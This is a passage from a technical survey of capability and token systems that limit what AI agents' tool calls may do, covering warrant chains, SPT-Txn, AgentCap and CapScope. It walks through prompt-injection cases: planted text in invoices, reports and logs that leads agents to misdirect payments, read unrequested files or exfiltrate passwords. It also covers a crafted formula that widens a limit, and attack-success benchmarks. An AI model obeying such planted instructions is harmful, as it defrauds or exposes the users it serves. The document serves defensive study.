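| `all` | A value that meets every one of several limits | The same limits or tighter ones, with others added if desired |
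| `any` | A value that meets at least one of several limits | Limits that each lie within one of the parent's |

The March version had four more kinds of limit: `pattern` for file-style patterns such as `/data/*`, `regex` for regular expressions, `cel` for formulas in Google's Common Expression Language, and `not` for the reverse of another limit. The June version removes them from the core list and replaces the pattern in its example with two permitted files, `/data/q3-report.pdf` and `/data/q4-report.pdf`.

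Once a warrant limits any argument of a tool, the enforcement point refuses every argument that the warrant does not list. For example, if a warrant for a payment tool limits `payee` and `amount` but leaves out `memo`, a call with a memo fails, and so does a call without an amount. To allow any memo, the issuer must list `memo` with the `wildcard` type. ScopeGate, in contrast, accepts any value for an argument that the operator has not restricted. The warrant's stricter rule protects against arguments that the issuer overlooked, such as an option to repeat the payment every month.

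The exception is a tool that the warrant lists with no limits, like `search_index` in the example. For such a tool, the enforcement point accepts any arguments with any values. An issuer who forgets every argument therefore grants full use of the tool and sees no error, whereas forgetting only one causes legitimate calls to fail.

If the parent lists any arguments for a tool, a child must list exactly the same ones. A child that added `memo` would require a memo in every call, so it would permit only calls that the parent refuses. A child that dropped `amount` would permit only calls without an amount, which the parent also refuses.

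### The six invariants

Let C(T) be the set of calls that warrant T permits, where each call consists of a tool and its arguments. The central rule is

C(child) ⊆ C(parent),

which means that the parent must permit every call that the child permits. In a chain of warrants T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, where T₀ is the root, the rule applies at each handoff, so

C(Tₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ C(T₁) ⊆ C(T₀).

Therefore, no agent in the chain, whatever text it has read, can pass on a permission that the root lacks. Niyikiza calls this rule capability monotonicity. It is the fourth of six invariants (conditions that must hold at every step). The other five stop an attacker from getting around it.

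The first invariant requires the parent's holder to sign the child. The enforcement point can verify this from the warrants alone, because the parent contains its holder's public key and the child contains a fingerprint of the key that signed it. The second invariant limits depth. Each child adds one to the count of handoffs, which cannot exceed the maximum, and a child may lower the maximum but not raise it. The third prevents a child from predating its parent or expiring after it.

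The fifth invariant requires each child to contain a hash of its parent, which ties the child to that parent. Suppose an orchestrator holds two warrants, A and B, which permit the same calls but belong to different tasks, and derives a child from A. Without the hash, someone could present the child as if it came from B, because the orchestrator's key matches both parents. This would matter if a manager had approved only task B or had canceled task A.

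The sixth is proof of possession. For every call, the agent signs a fresh message with the private key that matches the public key in its warrant. The message includes the warrant's identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and the time. Tool results and messages between agents can expose warrants, so Niyikiza assumes that other parties will sometimes get copies.

### Checking a chain

The agent sends the enforcement point the call, the proof and all the warrants from the root to the last one, called the leaf. The enforcement point also needs the public keys of the root issuers that it trusts. In the June version it takes these steps and refuses the call at the first failure:

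1. It refuses an empty chain.
2. It checks the size of each warrant and of the whole chain, and refuses if any identifier appears twice. The recommended limits are 64 KB for a warrant and 256 KB for a chain.
3. It verifies the root's signature with a trusted public key. It then checks that the root has depth zero, no parent hash, valid dates and exactly one list of tools.
4. For each parent and child, it verifies the child's signature with the key of the parent's holder. It then checks the depth, the dates, the tools, the limits on arguments and the parent hash.
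5. It checks that the number of warrants is one more than the leaf's depth.
6. It checks that the leaf lists the requested tool and that the arguments satisfy the leaf's limits.
7. It verifies the proof with the public key in the leaf. The identifier, tool and arguments in the proof must match the call, and the recommended tolerance for its time is 30 seconds either way.
8. It permits the call.

The enforcement point compares the call only with the leaf, since step 4 has already established that every warrant above the leaf permits any call the leaf permits. It must also verify the signature on each warrant before interpreting its contents. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged warrant built to overload the software that reads it.

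A warrant is usually 1 to 4 KB, and many web servers accept only 4 to 8 KB of headers per request. Niyikiza therefore advises sending the chain in the request body.

### The example under attack

Suppose five minutes after the issuer signed the root, the second agent asks to read `/data/q3-report.pdf`. Both warrants are still valid. The root's pattern covers the path, so the child legitimately narrows the root, and the child permits exactly that path. The agent signs the proof with its own key. Every check succeeds, and the tool returns the report.

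Suppose the report contains a planted instruction to also read `/data/q4-report.pdf`, and the model proposes that call. The harness signs a valid proof, as it does for any call the model proposes. The enforcement point refuses the call at step 6 because the child does not permit that file, even though the root does. It would refuse a call to `search_index` at the same step, because the orchestrator left that tool out of the child.

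The second agent might instead try to give itself more authority. If it edits its warrant to say `/data/*`, the orchestrator's signature no longer matches the contents. The agent can sign a new warrant for `/data/*` with its own key, since the root allows up to three handoffs. That signature is valid, but the warrant fails step 4 because its limit is broader than its parent's. If the agent attaches the new warrant directly to the root, the signature check fails because the orchestrator did not sign it.

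Finally, suppose a thief copies both warrants from a log. The thief can't sign a proof for the child without the second agent's private key, so step 7 fails. Madden asked on the mailing list what would stop an agent from using the broader root warrant, which it must receive as part of the chain. The agent would need the orchestrator's private key to sign a proof for the root.

A macaroon's holder deletes the earlier tag when adding a restriction, so the next holder never receives anything that could restore the broader permission. Niyikiza acknowledged that the warrant design lacks this property. Its chain still includes the broader permission, and only the secrecy of the parent's key prevents the next holder from using it.

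### Comparing one limit with another

Step 4 is the hardest to get right. To check that a child's limit lies within its parent's, code has to establish that the parent accepts every value the child accepts, and there may be infinitely many, whereas checking a path against a pattern involves only one path. The check is easy for a range, where code compares the ends, and for a list, where it looks up each item. For patterns and formulas, comparing the text can give the wrong answer.

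The March version's own pattern rule has this fault. It defines `*` as any run of characters without a slash, so `/data/*` matches `/data/q3-report.pdf` but not `/data/reports/q3.pdf`. But its comparison rule accepts `/data/reports/*` as a child of `/data/*`, because the text before the asterisk is longer and begins the same way. That child permits `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, which the parent does not, so C(child) is not a subset of C(parent). The commentary on the example describes `/data/*` as covering everything under `/data`, so Niyikiza may have intended the asterisk to match slashes too, which would make the comparison correct.

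Regular expressions are a richer pattern language. The March version does not standardize a dialect and almost entirely avoids comparing a child's expression with its parent's. The child must either copy the parent's expression character for character or name one exact value that matches it. This is safe but inflexible, since a holder who wants a slightly narrower expression has to go back to the root issuer.

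Formulas in the Common Expression Language can widen a permission in a less visible way. In that language `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". Suppose the parent's formula is `amount < 10000`. A child should keep that formula and add a further condition with "and", which can only reduce the set of permitted amounts. An attacker writes this instead:

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

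The text begins with the parent's formula followed by "and", so a check that looks only at the beginning accepts it. But the language applies "and" before "or", just as arithmetic applies multiplication before addition. It therefore reads the formula as

`((amount < 10000) && true) || (amount < 1000000)`,

which is true for any amount below 1,000,000. The child's ceiling is 100 times the parent's.

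The March version fixes this by requiring parentheses around every added condition. The attacker would then have to write `(amount < 10000) && (true || amount < 1000000)`. The "or" now affects only the added condition, and the ceiling stays at 10,000. The enforcement point counts opening and closing parentheses to confirm that each condition is enclosed. The count has to leave out parentheses inside quoted text, because including them could make the code misjudge where a condition ends.

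Negation reverses the comparison. If a parent forbids "a" and "b", a child that forbids only "a" is broader, though its list is shorter, and a child that forbids "a", "b" and "c" is narrower. The March version required the child's `not` to be identical to the parent's so that implementers wouldn't have to reverse the comparison inside every `not`. The `not_one_of` type, which the June version keeps, handles the simple case.

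By June, Niyikiza had moved patterns and formulas out of the core. Anyone who wants to add such a type to the shared registry must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes, never accepts a broader child, and gives the same answer in every implementation. The procedure may reject some children that are narrower. A policy language such as Cedar could serve as the basis for a type, provided the type can decide whether one policy permits only calls that another permits, as well as whether a policy permits a given call.

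The remaining nine types also reject some harmless children. If a parent allows any value except "a", a child that allows only "b" is narrower, but the June rules reject it because they let a child replace `not_one_of` only with a longer list of exclusions. The holder then has to ask the root issuer for a new warrant or pass on more authority than the next agent needs.

Niyikiza describes this comparison as the new part of the design and the other five invariants as established techniques. Formal verification was still in progress in June. A tool that checked every case with up to 8 limits and 8 values had found no counterexample. That is useful evidence for limits made of lists, but not a proof for larger cases. Verification of the rule for patterns was unfinished in March.

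### Tenuo's software and its tests

Tenuo's software derives and checks warrants, although it encodes them in a more compact format than the draft specifies. A developer can run the check inside the agent's program, in a separate process on the same machine, in a gateway, or in a server for the Model Context Protocol. Tenuo's adapters for LangChain, LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and several other toolkits can supply the per-call check that Mellafe Zuvic found missing. The software also records each decision in a signed receipt. In February 2026, Tenuo (2026) still described it as a beta.

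Niyikiza presented the company's test results at the [un]prompted conference in San Francisco on 4 March 2026. *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents*, a set of notes on the slides and recording, reports these figures:

| Test by Tenuo | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for a full check, including limits and proof of possession, on a Mac with an M3 Max chip | About 55 microseconds |
| Violations of limits or signatures that the software refused | 53 of 53 |
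| Automated attempts to bypass the checks | 5,700, with no success |
| Attack success rate with several agents | 90 percent without task-scoped warrants, 0 percent with them |

A thousand checks at 55 microseconds each take about a twentieth of a second, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to produce the calls. Sending the warrants over a network would take additional time.

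The fall from 90 to 0 percent is harder to interpret. Tenuo built the harness and ran the test, and Niyikiza told the audience that no public benchmark existed for delegation among agents. The notes give neither the models nor the number of runs, but they do report that the warrants did not change how many tasks the agents completed. A rate of zero shows that every attacker's goal in the harness lay outside the warrants and that the software enforced them, but not how often a warrant for ordinary work can be that narrow.

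A demonstration at the talk used two LangGraph agents to investigate a security incident. The investigating agent had a warrant to read the logs of one service. An attacker's instruction planted in the logs was to fetch stored passwords, but the software blocked the attempt because the path was outside the warrant. It also blocked an attempt to send data to an attacker's website, since the warrant did not include the web request tool. When another agent presented a stolen copy of the warrant, the proof of possession failed.

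Tenuo also found that a weak limit can let violations through even when the cryptography is sound. In one of its tests, the software blocked 87.5 percent of violations at first, and all of them after the limits were redesigned to account for the different ways of writing the same path or web address.

### What the design has to trust

All of this depends first on the root issuer. If it grants too much, or an attacker steals its signing key, the resulting chains pass every check. The March version notes that someone could also persuade the issuer to sign a broad warrant. The draft leaves each organization to decide which agents may receive which permissions.

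The enforcement point must carry out every step, and the agent must have no other route to the tool. The tool must also act on the resource that the argument names. If the enforcement point approves a path but the tool opens a different file, even a valid chain gives no protection.

Holders must keep their private keys secret, because a thief who obtains one can use the full authority of the matching warrant until it expires. Proof of possession doesn't defend against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. The planted text leads the model to propose a call, and the agent's own harness signs it, so only the limits in the warrant can stop it.

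It therefore matters who writes the limits in each child. At the talk, Niyikiza said that the orchestrator typically decides what to delegate, and that an organization can require a person to approve certain actions. If the orchestrator is a language model that has read an attacker's text, the attacker can influence the child warrant. In the example, planted text could lead the orchestrator to authorize `/data/q4-report.pdf` instead of `/data/q3-report.pdf`. That child would still satisfy all six invariants, because the root permits both files.

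Niyikiza recognizes this problem and presents the depth limit as a partial answer, because it bounds the number of agents that can make such choices. Injected text cannot cause any call to exceed the root. The narrower limits further down protect as firmly only if ordinary code derives them from trusted information, or if the agent that writes them has not yet read anything an attacker could have planted. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against model output in a policy would exclude child warrants that a model writes.

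### Revocation and replay

An enforcement point that never contacts the issuer cannot check whether the issuer has withdrawn a warrant. Suppose the orchestrator detects, five minutes after the issuer signed the root, that an attacker controls the second agent. The child warrant will remain valid for another 27 minutes, and nothing in the draft lets the orchestrator cancel it. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the specification and accepts this limitation in exchange for offline checking.

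The main remedy is to issue warrants that expire quickly. Niyikiza suggests that a leaf should last about as long as a single tool call and a root no longer than the whole task, although the recommended upper bound is 90 days. In March, Niyikiza described short lifetimes as equivalent to revocation in practice for most threats. In the June version, Niyikiza claims only that they limit how long damage can occur, which is more accurate because software can do a lot of harm in a few minutes.

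If an attacker steals the root issuer's key, an organization can configure its enforcement points to stop trusting that key. This invalidates every warrant that descends from it, including the legitimate ones. A future companion document may define a way to cancel a single warrant and its descendants. The enforcement points would then need to receive the cancellations, so checking would no longer be entirely offline.

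An attacker who cannot sign a proof could still replay one, for example by intercepting the proof and its chain for a payment of 98 dollars to the supplier. The signature covers the payee and the amount, so the attacker can't change either, but could send the same message again. The time in the proof limits this to about a minute, which is long enough for a second payment.

For payments, deletions and other actions with lasting effects, the draft therefore requires the enforcement point to remember the identifier of every proof it has accepted. If a company runs several enforcement points, they have to share this record, or an attacker could use the same proof once at each. Reliable protection against replay thus often needs a network connection, although the signatures do not. An optional field can name the enforcement point for which the agent made the proof, so that the others refuse it.

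Niyikiza considers the time window sufficient for calls that only read data, because repeating them causes no harm. Repeating such a call does not change the data, but a thief who replays a request for a confidential report within the minute may be sent the report.

Remembering old proofs also doesn't stop an agent from signing new ones. A warrant doesn't limit the number of calls, so one that permits a 98-dollar payment to the supplier permits any number of these payments until it expires. The payment tool or another control has to enforce any limit on the total.

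### SPT-Txn: a token for one transaction

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) narrows the last warrant much further. It uses a root token, delegated tokens that can only narrow the root's authority, and a transaction token that covers a single action and should expire within seconds. This is another individual IETF draft, with the status "Experimental", and Coetzee published its current version on 19 July 2026.

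A transaction token can contain an intent digest, which is a hash of the tool's name, its arguments and the resource it acts on. When the agent makes the call, the enforcement point computes the same hash from the request and refuses the call if the hashes differ. If the agent has declared a payment of 98 dollars to the supplier and then reads the planted line in the invoice, its token won't work for a payment to the attacker. A leaf warrant in Niyikiza's design can be equally specific if it sets an exact value for every argument, but it can also permit a range of calls, and the agent can use it repeatedly.

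The two designs also differ when a child token omits one of its parent's limits. In Niyikiza's design the child is invalid, while in Coetzee's it inherits the limit, so the enforcement point has to combine the limits from every token in the chain before it checks the call.

Coetzee lets a token refer to an entry in a signed list that shows whether the issuer has canceled the token. The enforcement point keeps a local copy of the list and never fetches it during a call, so a cancellation takes effect only when a new copy arrives. If the copy is missing or has expired, the enforcement point must refuse the call. Cancellations therefore can't go unnoticed indefinitely, but a failure in the system that distributes the list can stop legitimate work. Coetzee also relies on a record of used tokens to prevent replay.

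These formats may still change. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, takes a similar approach and anticipates converging with both Niyikiza's and Coetzee's.

The intent digest shows that the call matches what the agent declared, but it can't show that the user wanted it. Coetzee leaves that judgment to the policy on which tokens the issuer grants. If the agent reads the planted line first and then declares a payment to the attacker's account, the transaction token will match that payment. The only remaining protection is then a limit further up the chain that excludes the attacker's account.

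## A short-lived token for each call: AgentCap

Coetzee's transaction token covers a single action, but issuing it depends on a separate policy. AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, combines the policy and the token in one system. The policy checks where a sensitive argument came from, so it can block a payment to an account number that appears only in a stranger's email or file.

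### One payment from proposal to execution

AgentCap has three main parts. A wrapper sits between the agent and its tools and receives every call the model proposes. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for that call. A gateway in front of the tools runs only calls that come with a valid token. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker may control anything the model retrieves, including messages from other agents, but can't forge signatures or bypass the gateway.

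Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance and then pay $98 to a supplier, and types the supplier's account number in the request. The agent gets a token to read the balance, reads it and proposes the payment. Each tool's description lists a few purposes, called intents, and the model has to declare one. Here it declares `pay_bill`. The policy engine receives the call, its arguments and the intent, and checks seven conditions in order.

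| Step | Condition | The supplier's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is not in the sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated suspicious behavior | The agent has a clean record |
| 2 | The policy's catalog includes the tool | It includes `send_money` |
| 3 | Every protected argument has support in trusted context | The user typed the account number |
| 4 | The policy allows the declared intent for this tool | It allows `pay_bill` |
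| 5 | The agent's trust score reaches the tool's threshold | The starting score of 0.8 equals the threshold |
| 6 | The agent holds a valid token from the same session for every prerequisite | It holds one for `get_balance` |
| 7 | The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | The agent holds no conflicting token |

If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the intent. The token has an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it allows. The agent sends the token with its call. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, belongs to this agent and matches the requested action and resource. The call reaches the bank's tool only if every check passes.

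In 10,000 repetitions, issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying one took 79.9. Calls to language models took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), so issuing and verifying a token together take less than 1/7,000 of the time of the shortest call.

The token contains neither the recipient nor the amount, and the published description of AgentCap's gateway mentions only the action and the resource. The check on the recipient therefore works only if the gateway receives the same arguments that the policy engine approved. The wrapper, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat as trusted code, can ensure this. But nothing in the token would stop an attacker who obtained it and could pass as the agent from paying someone else before it expired. *Insuring Every Action* puts a hash of the exact action in each token, much like Coetzee's intent digest.

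### The rule for sending money

In the banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and has a budget of one call. The rule allows two intents, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`, and requires the agent to hold a token for `get_balance`. It also puts the tool in a group called `financial_write`. A policy can forbid an agent from holding tokens from two particular groups at once, so an operator could, for example, prevent an agent that can send money from also changing the account's password.

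Forbidding combinations of tokens protects less against data theft than it seems to. For example, a policy might forbid an agent from holding tokens to read medical records and to send email at the same time. But the records stay in the model's context after the medical records token expires, so if the engine counts only unexpired tokens, the agent can then get a token to send email and include the records. Rules that refer to earlier calls, like those in AWS's Dogwood, can avoid this problem.

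The budget has a similar gap because it limits the token, not the payment. If the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost, the model may propose the payment again, and none of the seven conditions checks whether it has already gone through. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving models uncertain results, such as a timeout or a missing confirmation, after high-risk actions. The model proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8 percent of 10,152 runs, and in 58 percent of the runs with a missing confirmation. A system that only remembered used tokens issued a new one for every repeated call.

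Xu and colleagues did not test AgentCap. Their remedy is to keep a lasting record of what the user confirmed and how many times it may be done. The system checks this record before it issues another token. The payment service must also recognize a repeated request, because the record can't show whether an interrupted payment reached the bank.

### Intent and provenance

The model writes the declared intent, so an attacker who can steer the model can steer the intent too. An agent that follows the planted line in the invoice will declare `pay_bill`, as it would for a genuine bill, and the policy allows that intent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the declaration isn't evidence of good behavior. It ties a token to one of the purposes the policy permits for the tool, so the agent can't use the token for an unrelated purpose. The engine does not compare the declared purpose with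 what the user asked for.

The provenance check gives more protection. The rule for `send_money` marks the recipient as a bound parameter, which means that its value needs support from a trusted source. The policy's author labels the user's request and selected fields that the application maintains as trusted, and free text from files, emails and other tool results as untrusted. During the task, AgentCap records the values that each source supplies. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted sources, but a recipient that also appears in a trusted source passes the check. In the invoice attack, the attacker's account number appears only in the invoice, so the payment fails at step 3 whatever intent the model declares.

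The same check can block a legitimate payment. If the user says only "pay this bill", as in the original invoice example, the supplier's account number has no more trusted a source than the attacker's, unless it also appears somewhere such as the user's saved payees. The policy's author could label the bill's text as trusted, but that would also let the attacker's number through. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user specifies, and it classes the bill-paying task as leaving arguments open. Another task asks the agent to refund an account whose number is in the user's request, so the check can find that number in a trusted source.

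The rule restricts who can be paid but not how much. If a planted line changed the amount from 98 dollars to 9,800, the payment would still meet all seven conditions as long as it went to the supplier. A ceiling on each payment, like ScopeGate's, could stop this, but the published `send_money` rule has none.

Wrong labels can undo almost all of the protection. Xu and colleagues tested this on their own system, which also relies on provenance. With correct labels, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe action, but 9,020 did when they labeled outside content as coming from the user.

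### The trust score

AgentCap keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent, and by default the score starts at 0.8. A normal outcome closes a hundredth of the gap between the score and 1:

t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t).

An anomaly cuts the score by 30 percent:

t′ = 0.7t.

Every refused call counts as an anomaly, and so does any completed call that the surrounding software labels as suspicious.

| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | What AgentCap revokes |
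|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392 | The agent's authority to write, which includes sending money |
| 3 | 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274 | All of the agent's capabilities, and the agent goes into the sandbox |

After the first anomaly, at 0.560, AgentCap revokes nothing, but the agent can't get a new token to send money because the `send_money` rule requires 0.8. By the formula for normal outcomes, the agent would need 79 of them in a row to reach 0.8 again. An innocent mistake, such as proposing a payment before getting a token for the balance, would have the same effect. An attacker could also stop the agent from paying the user's bills by planting text that provokes one refused call.

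Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. AgentCap put the agent in the sandbox after between one and ten anomalies, and a legitimate request succeeded in every trial. One trial started with a score of 0.6, which is too low for the published `send_money` rule, so the legitimate request there was presumably for something with a lower threshold. The trials measure how quickly AgentCap contains a misbehaving agent, but not how often legitimate work would lower the score.

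### Checking a policy before deployment

Because prerequisites and forbidden combinations interact, an author can easily write a policy that permits too much or makes ordinary work impossible. AgentCap includes a static analyzer, which checks the policy before any agent runs. For every pair of capabilities, it works out whether one agent could hold both at once. It warns of a possible leak if an agent could have permission to read sensitive data and to communicate with outsiders at the same time. It also checks whether an agent could obtain all the capabilities each declared workflow needs.

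The eight capabilities in a customer-service policy form 28 pairs. The analyzer found that the policy prohibited six of these pairs and left no route for a leak. It also found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because the capability's prerequisites conflicted with the rules on forbidden combinations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in the banking policy, and the analyzer then confirmed that all six of that policy's workflows were possible.

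Such conflicts are hard to spot by reading the rules one at a time, so the analyzer helps even careful authors. It doesn't flag sensitive arguments they forgot to bind or fields they forgot to label, although Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggest extending it to do so.

### Results on two benchmarks

Before running the benchmarks, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap's individual mechanisms in five small scenarios. In one, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a system with only expiry times and call limits admitted eight calls before its budget ran out. In two others, AgentCap rejected nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Its delegated tokens keep the parent token's action and resource and can only reduce the budget, lifetime and remaining delegation depth. These scenarios confirm that the code enforces its rules, and the benchmarks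 test whether the rules suit a wide range of tasks.

The first benchmark was AgentDojo. The second, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Each case starts just after the agent has fetched the planted text. For 30 of the goals, such as unlocking the user's front door, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 goals involve data theft, and the attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the private data and sends it to the attacker.

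All figures in this table are percentages, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap | Utility lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 11.7 |
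| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 5.9 |

According to the abstract, utility under attack falls by at most 4.18 points, but the detailed results show a fall of 11.86 points for GPT-4o on InjecAgent.

Each figure comes from a single run, which matters more for utility than for attack success. On AgentDojo, the utility loss without an attack is three of 97 tasks for GPT-4o and seven for GPT-5.4, and a second run might shift either number by a few tasks. InjecAgent had no measure of utility, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made 51 cases without attacks from its 17 user requests. The losses there are about six cases for GPT-4o and three for GPT-5.4. But random variation between runs can hardly explain the drop in successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, from 433 to about 48.

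AgentDojo's overall rate mostly reflects office work. *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down the cases in version 1.2.1, which also has 949 attacked cases. Of these, 560 are in the workspace setting and only 144 are in banking, where the rule for `send_money` applies.

InjecAgent is an easier test than AgentDojo for a system that limits tools. Its attacks always need a different tool from the one the user's request needs, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policy using the benchmark's list of the correct tool for each request. A rule that allowed only that tool would stop every attack. Such a rule would not be enough in AgentDojo, because Debenedetti and colleagues found that some attacks there need only the tools the user's task requires.

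Attack success rates on InjecAgent without a defense also depend on the setup. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) measured a rate of 8.3 percent for undefended GPT-4o with the benchmark's basic attacks, about a third of the rate in the AgentCap study. GPT-4o's rate with AgentCap was 8.63 percent, close to that undefended rate, so the size of the improvement on this benchmark may not be typical.

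### Attacks that still succeeded

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sorted the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o into three groups. Some attackers only wanted the agent to write something, such as a recommendation for a particular hotel. AgentCap checks tool calls, so it can't control the agent's answer to the user. Other attacks changed an argument that the policy did not bind. For example, an attack could increase the amount of a payment to the right supplier.

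In the remaining cases, the policy did bind the argument, but the attacker's value came from a field that nobody had labeled. AgentCap evidently accepts such a field as support for the argument. This goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which it would refuse the payment when a label is missing. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify both unbound arguments and unlabeled fields as gaps in the policy, since the engine correctly enforced the rules it had. That classification helps whoever has to fix the policy, but it doesn't reduce the user's loss.

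Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed each policy before the runs, so the gaps that let attacks on GPT-4o through should have been there for GPT-5.4 too. AgentCap also can't block an attack that only changes what the agent writes. The zeros for GPT-5.4 must therefore be partly due to the model's own resistance to these particular injections. Leong's tests showed that such resistance can depend on how the planted message is worded.

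### The comparison with Progent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent, an earlier system that checks each call against rules that a language model writes for the task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack and 59.64 percent under attack. AgentCap completed 78.35 and 74.88 percent, and its attack success rate was lower. Progent's generated rules often limited an argument to values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

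The two systems enforced their policies differently, but they also differed in who wrote them. People wrote AgentCap's policies, and GPT-4o wrote Progent's. Progent does better when people write or review its policies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 1.0 percent on AgentDojo when the system automatically accepted every change to the rules, and zero when a person reviewed the rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also measured zero for Progent with manually written policies and the model Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests are not exactly comparable with AgentCap's, because they used different setups and because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Progent's released software leaves out. Still, they suggest that much of AgentCap's lead came from having people write its policies.

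Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's tool schemas and descriptions of its user tasks. They followed good practice by not writing rules against particular injections and not changing the policies after seeing the results. But an operator who writes a policy for real users can't read their requests in advance, so AgentCap would probably refuse more legitimate calls in ordinary use than it did in these tests.

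Kodathala found that a cruder rule, a fixed list of known payees, reduced utility more. In a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, utility without an attack fell from 100 to 80 percent because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. AgentCap could allow such a payment if the user gave the account number in the request.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentCap's benchmark tests used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defense. Newer models often resist such attacks without any defense. In Kodathala's test, AgentDojo's standard attack failed against undefended Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash in all 20 banking cases run on each model.

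A defense with a low attack success rate against fixed attacks can also have serious weaknesses. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter in which a language model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. They then disguised the injections as harmless data and had another model revise the failed ones using feedback from the filter. Attack success in the Slack setting rose to 30 percent.

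AgentCap should hold up better than that filter in one respect, because its code rejects an account number that lacks trusted support, however the attack is worded. An adaptive attacker would instead look for an unbound argument, an unlabeled field or a useful value that the user happened to mention. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) ran adaptive attacks on AgentDojo against a different design. None succeeded, but the test used "oracle" policies, which assume that someone already knows what each task requires. AgentCap has not had a comparable test, and the attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o already show two kinds of gap that an attacker could look for.

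## Separate permissions for each coding agent: CapScope

AgentCap decides whether to allow a payment based on where the account number came from. That test is harder to apply to programming, because almost everything an agent needs to know, including which file contains the bug, is in files that strangers may have edited. CapScope, a system for coding agents by Bouras and colleagues that keeps permissions in a table instead of issuing tokens, also checks which agent is making the call. When several agents share a job, it gives each one only the permissions for its own part.

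### Tests on paths and commands

Bouras and colleagues define a capability Cap[e, φ] as a type of effect e paired with a test φ on the arguments. It covers a call (t, a) if t has effect e and φ(a) is true.

| Effect | Tools | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read` | The path is inside a given folder |
| Write | `write`, `edit` | The path is inside a given folder |
| Execute | `bash` | Each part of the command starts with a permitted command or only reads or lists files |

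The harness follows any links and `..` steps in a path to find the real location before comparing that location with a folder. An earlier version of Leong's deletion check didn't follow links. The harness also splits compound commands, so permission to run `pytest`, which runs Python tests, doesn't cover `pytest && curl`, in which `&&` adds a second command that contacts a website. The harness rejects any command that has another command embedded in its arguments.

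CapScope runs on Pi, an open-source coding agent that lets an extension stop a tool call before it happens. CapScope needs this ability, so an interface that only reported calls would not be enough.

### Mint, Derive and Invoke

Mint is the rule that creates authority. From the user's request and the project's file names, a model predicts which reads, writes and commands the job will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a policy P. If I is the trusted input, the policy produces a set of capabilities C = P(I), and the harness adds them to the task's ceiling D:

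D → D ∪ C.

The ceiling starts empty, so it now equals C. It is the most that the agents can have between them. The orchestrator also has a store of capabilities for its own calls, which can be smaller than the ceiling. For example, an orchestrator that can only read files may still grant another agent permission to write them.

Derive applies when the orchestrator delegates a subtask. The model requests a set of capabilities C′ for the new agent, and the harness adds any that the agent's role requires but the model left out. The harness then gives the agent the store

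Σ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}.

Here c′ ⪯ c means that the two capabilities have the same effect and c covers every call that c′ covers. The harness drops a request that is too broad instead of trimming it. If the ceiling allows writing in `src/` and the model requests write access to the whole project, the agent gets no write access at all from that request. An agent that delegates further can pass on only what its own store covers. Niyikiza's warrants follow the same principle but need signatures because the agents handle them.

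Invoke is the check on each call. The harness runs a call (t, a) only if some Cap[e, φ] in the calling agent's own store Σ covers it. Otherwise it refuses the call and tells the model.

Injected text can't expand the ceiling, because only Mint adds to it and Mint runs before any agent reads a file. Derive and Invoke can only narrow what the ceiling permits. The user can approve an extra capability during the job, which counts as a new Mint, but the model can't approve its own request.

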